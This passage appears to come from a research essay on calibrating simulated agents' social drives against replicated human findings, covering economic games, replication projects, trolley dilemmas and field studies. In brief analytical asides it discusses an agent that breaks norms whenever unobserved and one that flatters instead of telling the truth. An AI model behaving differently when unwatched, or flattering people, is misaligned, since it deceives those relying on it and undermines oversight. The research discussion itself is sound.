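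In their comparison, Burton-Chellew and West also assume that the shares of the types do not depend on group size or returns, whereas Baader and colleagues found that conditional cooperation does respond to payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West did test several versions in which altruists persist longer when contributions do more good, but these fitted the data worse than learning did. Confusion probably accounts for a considerable part of ordinary contributions, but the difference between contributions with human partners and with computer partners shows that it doesn't account for all of them.

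That difference is the better target for an agent. An agent with no social drive that begins by choosing at random and learns from its earnings will contribute about half its endowment at first and less over time, so a decline in contributions is not evidence of sympathy. An agent with a sympathy drive should contribute more when it believes its partners have feelings. The experimenter should vary this belief while keeping the partners' behaviour the same.

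### Comparing distributions

In the twin study *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, participants gave 9.98 tokens on average when the others gave 20, with a standard deviation of 9.14. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 10, so most people must have given almost nothing or almost everything. An agent that gave 10 would match the average but behave like few of the participants.

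In an invented human sample of ten people, three are free riders, two give half of what the others give, and five match the others exactly. One simulated population has ten identical agents that each give 60 per cent of what the others give, and another has four free riders and six exact matchers. All three groups contribute an average of 0, 6 and 12 tokens when the others give 0, 10 and 20, so comparing average schedules cannot distinguish them.

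The Wasserstein distance can distinguish the identical agents from the mixed population. When the others give 10, the human contributions in order are 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, and every identical agent gives 6. The differences add up to 3 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 40, and dividing by ten people gives a distance of 4 tokens. The mixed population differs from the human sample only for the two people who give 5, by 5 tokens each, so its distance is (5 + 5)/10 = 1 token. The last column of the table adds agents that give these same ten human contributions no matter what the others give.

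| Others' average | Identical agents | Mixed agents | Agents that ignore others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The agents that ignore others match the human distribution perfectly in the middle row, so a test needs to cover the whole schedule. It also needs a margin that realistically allows for sampling error. Two random samples of 44 people from the invented human population would differ by about 0.8 tokens on average when the others give 10, almost as much as the mixed agents differ from the humans. With samples as small as the Zurich one, an experimenter could reject the identical agents but not the mixed ones.

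The two populations also behave differently over time. If both begin with an average contribution of 6 tokens, the identical agents contribute only 0.06 by round 10. In the mixed population, where exact matchers start at 10, about 13 per cent of randomly formed groups of four contain only matchers and never decline, which keeps the overall average at about 1.4. The experimenter can therefore also validate the simulation against the variation between groups, which the contribution tables don't contain.

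### Where variety could come from

An experimenter could produce the mixed population by giving six agents in ten a value of *b* above 0.6 and the rest a lower one. Agents with identical drives could also come to differ through experience, if some grew up among reliable contributors and others among free riders, or they could choose partly at random. All three mechanisms could produce the same distribution in a single session, so telling them apart requires other kinds of data.

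| Observation | Drive strengths differ | Experience differs | Choices are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people answer months later | Similar answers | Similar, unless experience has changed them | Unrelated answers |
| People play hundreds of games with the same group | Differences persist | Differences shrink | Individuals keep changing |
| Identical twins compared with fraternal twins | More alike | About equally alike | No resemblance |

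The imperfect stability over five months suggests that some of the differences between people last and some are noise. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* followed 94 people through up to 400 ten-round games each. Most learned to defect earlier and earlier, but a substantial minority remained conditional cooperators throughout. This is evidence against explaining the lasting differences by inexperience that a few more rounds would correct. They could still come from upbringing, since even 400 games cannot erase its effects.

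The twin study found fairly low heritability, though it was somewhat higher for decisions about how much to give when others give a lot. Low heritability is compatible with an innate drive, because a drive that was equally strong in everyone would explain none of the differences between people. The result does suggest that differences in drive strength are not the main reason people fall into different types of cooperator. An experimenter could reasonably start by giving every agent the same drives, setting the amount of noise to match how much people's answers change when they repeat a decision, and varying the agents' upbringing. The experimenter would add differences in drive strength only if those agents failed to reproduce the mix of types found in people.

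## Which adult social-behaviour effects replicate

Many laboratories have run public goods games, and it is well established that contributions fall over the rounds. Social psychologists more often study what changes behaviour, and have reported, for example, that people cooperate more when they have to hurry. Such effects could be useful for testing a specification, because each one predicts how an agent should react when one feature of its situation changes, but many come from a single small experiment. Some disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiment, as infants' preference for helpers did in ManyBabies 4.

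### Large replication projects

In a direct replication, researchers recreate the conditions they believe are sufficient to produce a finding and test it on new participants. They usually preregister the study by publishing the design and analysis plan before collecting data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the study before anyone knows the results, which removes much of the pressure to find an effect (Center for Open Science, *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?*, 2018).

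Five large replication projects cover social behaviour. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) covers 18 experiments from two economics journals. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tested 28 findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. The broadest project, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

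| Project | Replicated | Typical effect, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 36% | 49% |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 61% | 66% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 62% | 46% |
| Klein and colleagues, 2018 | 54% | 25% |
| Tyner and colleagues, 2026 | 49% | 42% |

"Replicated" here means that the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. The last column is only roughly comparable between rows, since some projects report means and others medians. The success rate depends on the criterion, and ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across the thirteen criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied. In their sample, economics papers did no better than psychology papers (42.5 and 49 per cent), so an effect doesn't deserve more trust just because economists found it.

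*Many Labs 2* gives little support to the common suggestion that effects that fail to replicate exist only in certain populations. Results depended much more on which effect the laboratories tested than on where they tested it, and only one of the effects that were near zero overall varied significantly between samples.

### Why published effects are too large

Journals prefer significant results, and small studies reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.3, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With 40 people per group, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so it is significant only above about 0.44 (1.96 standard errors). About 27 per cent of such studies would reach significance, and their average estimate would be 0.57, nearly twice the true effect. If journals publish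 only those studies, the literature will look consistent but overstate the size of the effect.

Researchers can make this worse by trying several analyses and reporting only one that gives a significant result. Tyner and colleagues examined all the claims in 200 papers and estimated that 90 per cent were significant, far more than expected if researchers reported everything they tested.

### Cooperation under time pressure

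In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a four-person public good when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. The researchers argued that daily life teaches people to cooperate intuitively and that reflection makes them more selfish. A designer could reproduce this with an agent whose habits are cooperative and whose slower planning is selfish.

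Bouwmeester and colleagues' *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study. But when the analysis included everyone, the difference was −0.37 points.

Excluding participants who miss a time limit can create a false effect of time pressure. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 60 per cent, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 40 per cent. If time pressure changes nobody's contribution, the group under pressure and the group told to wait should both average 50 per cent. But the slow people under pressure miss the ten-second limit, and excluding them raises that group's average to 60. Nearly everyone told to wait can do so, so the average in that group stays at about 50.

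Before people played, Rand, Greene and Nowak also asked them to write about a time when intuition had served them well or reflection badly, or the reverse. Camerer and colleagues repeated this with 2,136 people instead of 343. The correlation between the condition and the contribution fell from *r* = 0.141 to 0.026 and was no longer significant. A 2020 meta-analysis by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues found a small overall effect of intuition on cooperation, but it came entirely from six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions.

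### Eyes, oxytocin and the Ten Commandments

Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported in 2005 that people playing a dictator game gave more when the computer screen showed stylized eyes. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues found in two meta-analyses that images of eyes increased neither the amount people gave nor the proportion who gave anything. This isn't evidence against Approval Reward, because a person who wants approval has no reason to seek it from a picture. The double-blind dictator games, in which real anonymity roughly halved giving, test that drive more directly.

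In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested whether oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, affects behaviour in the trust game. An investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Of the 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 who had inhaled a placebo. In a simulation, the hormone might correspond to a temporary increase in *f*, the degree to which the agent treats a stranger as a friend. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, published a registered replication in 2020. It had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but found none. An exploratory analysis suggested that oxytocin might increase trust among distrustful people who have had no contact with the trustee, but the researchers picked out this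 subgroup afterwards, so the result is too weak a basis for designing an agent.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that moral reminders reduce cheating. Students reported how many number puzzles they had solved and could exaggerate to earn more. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled ten books. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018. In their main analysis of 4,674 people across 19 laboratories, students given the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more.

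### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. An agent would show it if approval had diminishing returns, because an agent that already thought well of itself would gain little from another good deed. In 2015 Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg averaged 91 studies and found an effect of *d* = 0.31, although their earlier attempts to replicate one well-known licensing experiment had failed. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the literature with two corrections for missing negative results. One gave −0.05 and the other 0.18, so the estimate depends on assumptions about unpublished studies.

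A more recent meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found much stronger licensing when others had observed the first good deed. That would make sense if people were managing their reputations, and it would favour a drive for other people's approval over one for a good self-image. The hypothesis is promising and worth testing in a preregistered experiment, but the evidence comes mostly from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

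### Effects that held up

Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton reported in 2008 that people were happier after spending money on others than on themselves. This finding is unusually relevant to simulated drives because happiness is closer to a reward than most behaviour is. In a registered replication in 2020, Aknin and colleagues had 712 students buy something for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for a stranger reported greater happiness. Remembering such spending, rather than doing it, made no difference to happiness in a sample of 1,950 adults and a small difference in a sample of 5,199. The effect is probably real, but its size depends on the method, and part of it may come from people reporting how they think a generous person should feel.

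The effect is larger for cooperation in groups. In a 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, five people could each take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group, so restraint benefited only strangers. Three people who take 10 and two who take 20 remove 70 and ruin the pool. If everyone votes and must take the median vote, the same five people remove 50 and the pool survives. Voting preserves the pool if a majority is restrained. When Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an effect of *r* = 0.832, compared with 0.816 in the original. Selfish agents would vote for 20 and ruin the pool either way, so the result requires some motive for restraint, which could be sympathy, fairness or a desire for approval.

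They also confirmed that people earn more from a shared resource when they can talk to one another, although the effect fell from 0.631 to 0.344. With only 42 observations, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.59, so only the direction of the effect is a usable target. They confirmed too that people are more willing to give to a charity when another donor has already paid its overheads (0.223 originally, 0.182 in the replication). An agent with only Sympathy Reward should do the same if it believes that more of its money will then reach the recipients.

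An effect can replicate even when the original interpretation is wrong. In 2010 Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported that adults detected a ball faster if a cartoon character believed it was there, which suggested that people track others' beliefs automatically. The effect was larger in the replication (0.586, up from 0.450). But Jonathan Phillips and colleagues had shown in 2015 that the pattern came from the timing of a button press meant to check attention. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replication can share the same flaw.

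### Calibrating a drive to an inflated effect

Suppose dictators give 28 per cent when nobody watches and 33 per cent when somebody does, but a small published study puts the second figure at 38. An experimenter extends the earlier reward function with a term for approval, which applies only when the agent is observed:

*r* = (1 − *g*) − *α*(1 − 2*g*)² + *kg*

The best gift is now ½ − (1 − *k*)/(8*α*), so an observer raises giving by *k*/(8*α*). With *α* = 0.57, the published increase of 0.10 gives *k* = 0.10 × 4.56 = 0.46. The true increase of 0.05 gives 0.23.

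Doubling the drive can change the agent's decision in another situation. For example, flattering a friend might earn the agent as much approval as giving away the whole sum, but lead the friend into a mistake for which the agent loses 0.3 in sympathy. The agent would then tell the truth with *k* = 0.23 and flatter with *k* = 0.46.

The distortion is worse where the formula is curved. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, doubling a responder's lowest acceptable share from 0.20 to 0.40 raises *a* sixfold, from 0.33 to 2.

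Halving every published effect to correct for this shrinkage would make most real effects too small and leave those that fail to replicate far too large, because the average combines two very different groups. In Camerer and colleagues' project, the effects that replicated were on average 74.5 per cent of their original size, while those that failed were 0.3 per cent.

### Absent effects and unestablished ones

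A failed replication may mean that an effect is absent or that the evidence is too weak to tell. To show that an effect is absent for practical purposes, researchers need a confidence interval that lies wholly within an equivalence margin around zero. Klein and colleagues showed this for the claim that thinking about immoral acts makes people want cleaning products. The original effect was *d* = 1.02, and theirs was 0.00, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.04. Verschuere's results show the same for the claim that moral reminders reduce cheating, with an interval that excludes a reduction of more than a tenth of a puzzle.

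Where no natural margin exists, Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" method sets one at the effect size the original study would have had a 33 per cent chance of detecting. For the intuition experiment with 343 people, that is about *r* = 0.08. The replication's 90 per cent interval ends at about 0.06, so the original study had too few participants to give useful evidence about an effect this small. A tiny positive effect remains possible.

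The evidence for moral licensing is inconclusive because plausible corrections give different answers. I would say the same of the watching-eyes effect if the meta-analyses were the only evidence, since they share the weaknesses of the studies they combine.

Even when a replication clearly finds no effect, that is evidence only about what the experiment changed. *Many Labs 2* also tested whether people become happier when comparing themselves with others leads them to feel more respected and admired. The original effect was 0.57, and the replication gave −0.04, with an interval from −0.09 to just below zero. This may be only weak evidence against Approval Reward, because a brief imagined comparison might do little to change how admired people feel.

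### A rule for admitting an effect

An effect should become reference data only if researchers preregistered the test, several laboratories took part, the interval around the effect's size is narrow enough for the intended margin, and a control condition separates the drive under test from at least one alternative. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want, and using several laboratories makes it less likely that one team's procedure produced the effect. The control matters most for a specification, because an effect that every candidate drive predicts can't be used to choose between them.

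Few of the effects above meet the whole rule. Voting comes close, with an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.93 in the replication, but that result comes from 22 groups tested by one team. Spending on others meets the rule for direction only. For effects that nobody has repeated, researchers' forecasts can help decide which to test first. In the 2018 project, their forecasts in betting markets were correct for 18 of the 21 outcomes, according to the Center for Open Science.

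Moral reminders qualify as a null result, which also provides a target. An agent that cheats much less after a reminder of the Ten Commandments differs from people, even if its behaviour looks sensible. By contrast, an effect that is not established provides no target, so an agent should neither gain nor lose credit for showing it.

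## Moral judgments and moral behaviour

Moral judgments are much easier to collect on a large scale than social behaviour. Anyone with an internet connection can say whether it is right to kill one person to save five, while researchers studying behaviour may have to bring people together, pay them or give them electric shocks. Datasets of moral judgments are therefore very large and cover many countries. But a social drive should affect what people do, and several experiments have found that people's moral judgments predict their behaviour poorly.

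### Trolleys, cars and questionnaires

Much of this research uses trolley problems. In the Switch version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man in front of the trolley. In Loop, which lies between the two, the bystander only diverts the trolley, but the body of the worker on the other track stops it. Participants say what the bystander should do, and the score is the percentage who choose the sacrifice.

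*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81 per cent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages varied, especially within Asia. About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, so the sample does not represent any country's population.

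The Moral Machine was a website built mainly to study self-driving cars. Visitors chose whom a car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries.

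In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues published a study of 27,502 people in 45 countries to find out why pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others seems worse than diverting the trolley towards him. In every group of countries, people approved less of sacrificing someone when the bystander had to use their own physical force. In Western countries, force mattered more when the death was a means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. Elsewhere, the evidence for this difference depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

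Questionnaires cover a wider range of moral concerns. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, people rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered or showed disrespect for authority are to right and wrong. It gives separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight the five more evenly. Questionnaire samples can still have the usual bias towards students. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* compares moral judgments across 35 countries, but its 6,665 participants came from 41 universities and had an average age under 22.

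A fourth kind of data is people's judgments of vignettes, short stories in which someone causes harm deliberately or by accident. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues reported the judgments of 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, on wrongs such as theft and poisoning a water supply. In all ten societies, people took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree. Intentions affected judgments a lot in Los Angeles, but very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

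People who ignore intentions in a judgment may still understand them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community is then responsible for repairing the damage. Yet these people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs in other cases, and understand the distinction even for incest. A vignette score therefore reflects both people's ability to understand intentions and a local rule about when intentions matter.

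### Universal patterns and innate drives

People everywhere rank the three trolley problems in the same order, so Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain the ranking better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. Parents in every society have good reason to teach children not to push people, and far less reason to teach them about railway switches, so similar upbringings could produce the same ranking.

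The level of approval is even weaker evidence of an innate drive. Awad and colleagues cite data showing that acceptance of sacrifice in dilemmas like Footbridge has risen over the last few decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Innate drives cannot have changed that quickly, so an experimenter who calibrated an agent to the 51 per cent would be matching the opinions of a generation.

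A simple sympathy drive does not reproduce the order either. With the reward *k* × *f* × *e*, if each death counts as −1 and the agent likes everyone equally, sacrificing one person to save five improves its reward by 4*kf* in all three versions, so it should always do it. To behave differently in Footbridge, the agent needs a penalty *h* for harming someone itself, so that it acts only when 4*kf* > *h*. The human percentages would then imply that *h* exceeds 4*kf* for about 19 per cent of people in Switch and 49 per cent in Footbridge. But *h* could be an innate aversion to violence or a learned rule against it, and the answers do not show which.

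### When the consequences are real

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worried in *Revisiting External Validity* that sacrificial dilemmas lack realism. Experiments in which participants believe their choices have consequences support that concern, though their results differ in direction.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another participant, whom they had met, would receive a painful electric shock in each of 20 rounds. In every round they could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. They then watched a video of the other person's hand reacting, which was actually a recording of an accomplice. Participants could keep what they had not spent, multiplied at random by up to ten. On average they kept £12.52 of the £20, while another 26 people, who only imagined the situation, said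 they would keep £1.53.

When the researchers asked 88 other people to predict the result, 74 per cent wrongly thought that people would protect the victim more when the shocks were real. FeldmanHall and colleagues exaggerate when they say that the rule against harming others has "surprisingly little influence" once money is at stake. Participants spent £7.48 on average, which would have been worth about £41 to them if all multipliers from 1 to 10 were equally likely. Few dictator games show people giving up so much for a stranger.

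The two groups' tasks also differed in more than whether the shocks were real. The imagining group read a short description and answered one question, while the other group felt a sample shock and then made 20 decisions. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gradually added context to the imagined version, and the answers moved closer to real behaviour, so part of the gap came from how little context the original description gave. Even so, an experimenter who calibrated sympathy to the imagining group's answers would expect people to spend 92 per cent of their money on the other person, when they actually spent 37 per cent.

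In an experiment with mice, people were more willing to harm one animal to spare others than hypothetical answers suggested. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told students that a cage of five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to a cage with one mouse. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 per cent let the five be shocked, compared with 34 per cent of the 83 students who imagined the situation. No mouse received a shock, and the average student was 55 per cent sure that none would. Because people's answers overstated kindness in the first experiment and reluctance to do harm in the second, no single correction can convert judgments into predictions of behaviour.

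*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that gave people real shocks. Each of 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. They then watched the result and faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision the second time, mainly to share the pain more evenly. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision did not help to predict the second. This is compatible with only a third switching, because if 80 per cent of people redirect the shock each time, regardless of what they did before, 32 per cent will switch.

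The second choice is a useful test of a specification. Suppose one agent minimizes the total number of shocks, while another minimizes the sum of the squares of each person's shock count. The table shows each agent's score for each option.

| Situation | Agent | Shock the pair | Shock the third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Total | 2 | 1 |
| First choice | Squares | 2 | 1 |
| The third person has had one shock | Total | 3 | 2 |
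| The third person has had one shock | Squares | 3 | 4 |
| The pair have had one shock each | Total | 4 | 3 |
| The pair have had one shock each | Squares | 8 | 3 |

Both agents redirect the first shock. The first agent then shocks the same person again, while the second spares that person. Traditional dilemmas leave out this history, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish the two agents. Since most participants did not switch, giving every agent the second agent's rule would also be wrong.

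Some participants also said that pain was easier to bear in company, while others said they wanted to leave the matter to fate and avoid responsibility. An agent that considers only the number of shocks cannot reproduce these reasons.

### Moral hypocrisy

Daniel Batson and colleagues studied moral hypocrisy, Batson's term for wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. In experiments published from 1997 onwards, each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a second person, who would believe the assignment was random. One task could earn raffle tickets and the other was dull. Most participants took the better task, although very few said this was the most moral choice.

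When the experimenters provided a coin, about half the participants flipped it. Around 90 per cent of those who did still got the better task, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a fair coin, so some must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when participants sat facing a mirror. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough.

A simulated agent gets separate scores for the principle it states, whether it flips the coin, and how it finally assigns the tasks. An agent with a strong enough Sympathy Reward might give the other person the better task without flipping a coin. An agent with Approval Reward might flip the coin because it likes to think of itself as fair, then find an excuse to ignore an unwelcome result. Hypocrisy can therefore be evidence of a social drive, though it is also a reason not to take people's stated principles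 at face value.

### What hypothetical answers predict

The students in the mouse experiment had also rated their approval of sacrifice in ten traditional dilemmas on a five-point scale. Each additional point multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14 in the imagined version and 1.35 in the real one. Only the first figure differed significantly from 1, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that the ratings do not predict real choices. But the published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real version, which includes 2.14. Evans and Brandt (2019) compared the two relationships directly in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* and found no significant difference. The experiment was therefore too imprecise to show that the ratings predict imagined choices better than real ones.

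Later experiments found some predictive value. In the study with human recipients, answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted real choices, according to the published abstract, though Bostyn himself calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley's tracks with $1 payments to other participants. The 301 players had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen to minimize deaths were more likely to minimize lost payments.

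A social drive may not have produced this connection. Traits such as psychopathy and faith in humanity did not predict the choices in the way Dickinson had expected. The most reliable personal predictor was cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it, and Dickinson suggests that it may link the two sets of choices. The same people may have worked out the numbers carefully both times.

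Joshua Greene, whose experiments did much to establish trolley problems in psychology, defends them on different grounds. Plunkett and Greene (2019) argue in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* that the most interesting result is the contrast between cases such as Switch and Footbridge. That contrast is a good reason to score the difference between two versions of a dilemma, as with the helping tasks and economic games. But it may not appear in behaviour. In the experiments with human recipients, physical proximity to the targets did not significantly affect what people chose, although Bago and colleagues found that physical force affected judgments everywhere they tested. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much milder than pushing a man to his death, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

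Judgments may be worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour. Colman (2019) points out that most researchers who use these dilemmas want to explain moral judgment, which the mouse experiment did not measure. People also judge one another's choices in daily life, so judgments are part of the social world an agent would have to live in. But judgments can also change when a situation becomes real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, whether people thought someone should press a button depended on that person's role in a game show, and the effect reversed when the researchers staged the show instead of only describing it.

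### Why judgments are a doubtful test of a drive

A verbal judgment requires language, which most simulated agents with social drives do not have. A programmer can add a language system, but the agent's answers will then depend on that system's training as well as on the drive. Verbal judgments also draw on taught principles. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, people in individualistic cultures are more likely to justify judgments by abstract principles, and people in collectivist cultures by convention.

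Answers to trolley questions also affect how other people see the respondent, but they help no one, since the workers on the track are imaginary. Awad and colleagues cite experiments in which people who endorsed sacrifice seemed less trustworthy and were less popular as partners. They therefore looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Fewer people endorsed sacrifice in societies with low relational mobility, where old friends are hard to replace. Across 23 countries, the correlation between relational mobility and endorsing sacrifice in the Switch dilemma was 0.67. A few Asian countries account for most of this pattern, and the experiments on trustworthiness took place in Western countries, so the idea that concern for reputation explains it is still a conjecture. If it is right, trolley answers are better evidence about Approval Reward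 than about Sympathy Reward.

Language models show that an agent can closely match human moral judgments without sympathy, that is, with *k* = 0. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Some of the scenarios may have been in the model's training text, but that would strengthen the objection. OpenAI had trained the model to predict text and give answers that people liked, and its reward did not depend on what happened to anyone in the scenarios.

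Psychopathy may be a human parallel. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that imprisoned psychopaths judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that the prisoners knew right from wrong but did not care. The result is not settled, because other researchers have found that some psychopaths judge differently. It still illustrates why a correct moral judgment is weak evidence of concern for others.

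### Judgments as a test of learned norms

Judgment data are the right target for testing whether an agent has learned local norms. They can also supply *n* in the earlier model of giving, where *n* is the share that people in a society regard as right.

The findings on intention suggest a direct test of norm learning. An experimenter could raise copies of an agent, with the same reward function, in two simulated villages. Adults in one village excuse accidental harm, and adults in the other condemn it as strongly as deliberate harm. Each copy then meets one individual who has harmed somebody by accident and another who did so on purpose. The experimenter measures how much more the copy avoids or punishes the second individual, so the test does not require language. That difference should be large in the first village, as in Los Angeles, and small in the other, as in Yasawa.

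The test should use new incidents, so that the agent cannot pass by repeating reactions it has seen, but they should involve the same kind of wrong. Barrett and colleagues found that the weight people give to intentions depends on the type of offence, such as theft or poisoning, so an agent that applied one rule to every offence would be unlike people.

An agent that learns norms as people do may also pick up habits that its designer doesn't want. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults condemned wrongs less severely if they had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of them. An agent that reproduced this pattern would pass as a learner of human norms, but few designers would want it to object less to cruelty when an authority approved.

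An agent can also know a norm without being motivated by it. To check for this, the experimenter can test whether the agent predicts which actions others will condemn, then give it a chance to gain by breaking the norm unseen. If it predicts condemnation correctly but breaks the norm whenever nobody is watching, it has learned what people approve of but shows no sign of the pride in following norms that Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward.

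## Helping and honesty in the field

People playing economic games give up real money, so their choices are a better guide to conduct than their moral judgments. But they know that a researcher is recording what they do. Field studies observe people who don't know they are being studied, so these studies seem the natural source of reference data for an agent that should care about people in ordinary life. But researchers have less control in the field, and it is often unclear which motive a field study measures.

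### The case against laboratory generosity

The economists Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that laboratories often exaggerate everyday generosity. In their model, the utility of an action *a* is

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes are *v*, the strength of the social norm against the action is *n*, and *s* is the amount of scrutiny. More scrutiny makes a selfish action morally costlier, so people should behave better in a laboratory than where nobody is watching.

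List tested this with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. He then sent accomplices to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. If a buyer seemed unable to have the card graded, or unlikely to come back, the price had little effect on the card's quality. Fruit pickers on a British farm behaved similarly. Under their pay scheme, working harder reduced their colleagues' earnings, and the pickers held back only when colleagues could see them. This result favours Approval Reward over sympathy, though the pickers may also have feared their colleagues' anger.

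Selection may also matter, because people who volunteer for experiments tend to have a higher need for approval. The dealers who declined List's laboratory invitation were less generous at the show, but the difference was not significant. In one set of dictator games, though, students recruited during class gave more than volunteers did.

Laboratory experiments also remove options that people have elsewhere. In an experiment by Edward Lazear and colleagues, many people who shared money in a dictator game preferred to avoid the game when they could, and some paid to do so. Effects seen in a typical hour-long experiment may also fade later. Uri Gneezy and List found that workers who received unexpectedly high pay worked harder for a few hours and then no harder than other workers.

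Levitt and List add that laboratories can also understate generosity, since people may behave better in front of their children or close friends than among anonymous strangers. An experimenter therefore can't estimate everyday giving by subtracting a fixed amount from laboratory giving.

### Effects and their direction

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that the purpose of a laboratory is to isolate causes. They write an outcome as

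*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ)

where *Y* might be a worker's effort and *X*₁ the wage. The effect of *X*₁ usually depends on the other causes, and this is as true at a card show as in a laboratory. If someone wants to know about a third setting, neither of the first two is automatically more informative. A laboratory can at least hold the other causes fixed, and can vary scrutiny itself to see how much it matters.

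Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) claim more modestly in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that the direction of an effect should carry over to other settings even if its size does not. This requires that raising *X*₁ always changes *Y* in the same direction, and that no other condition reverses the effect. For example, in the reward function used earlier for an observed dictator, doubling *α* halves the observer's effect on giving but cannot reverse it. Kessler and Vesterlund quote Levitt and List as accepting that qualitative findings probably generalize, so the two sides disagree less than the debate suggests.

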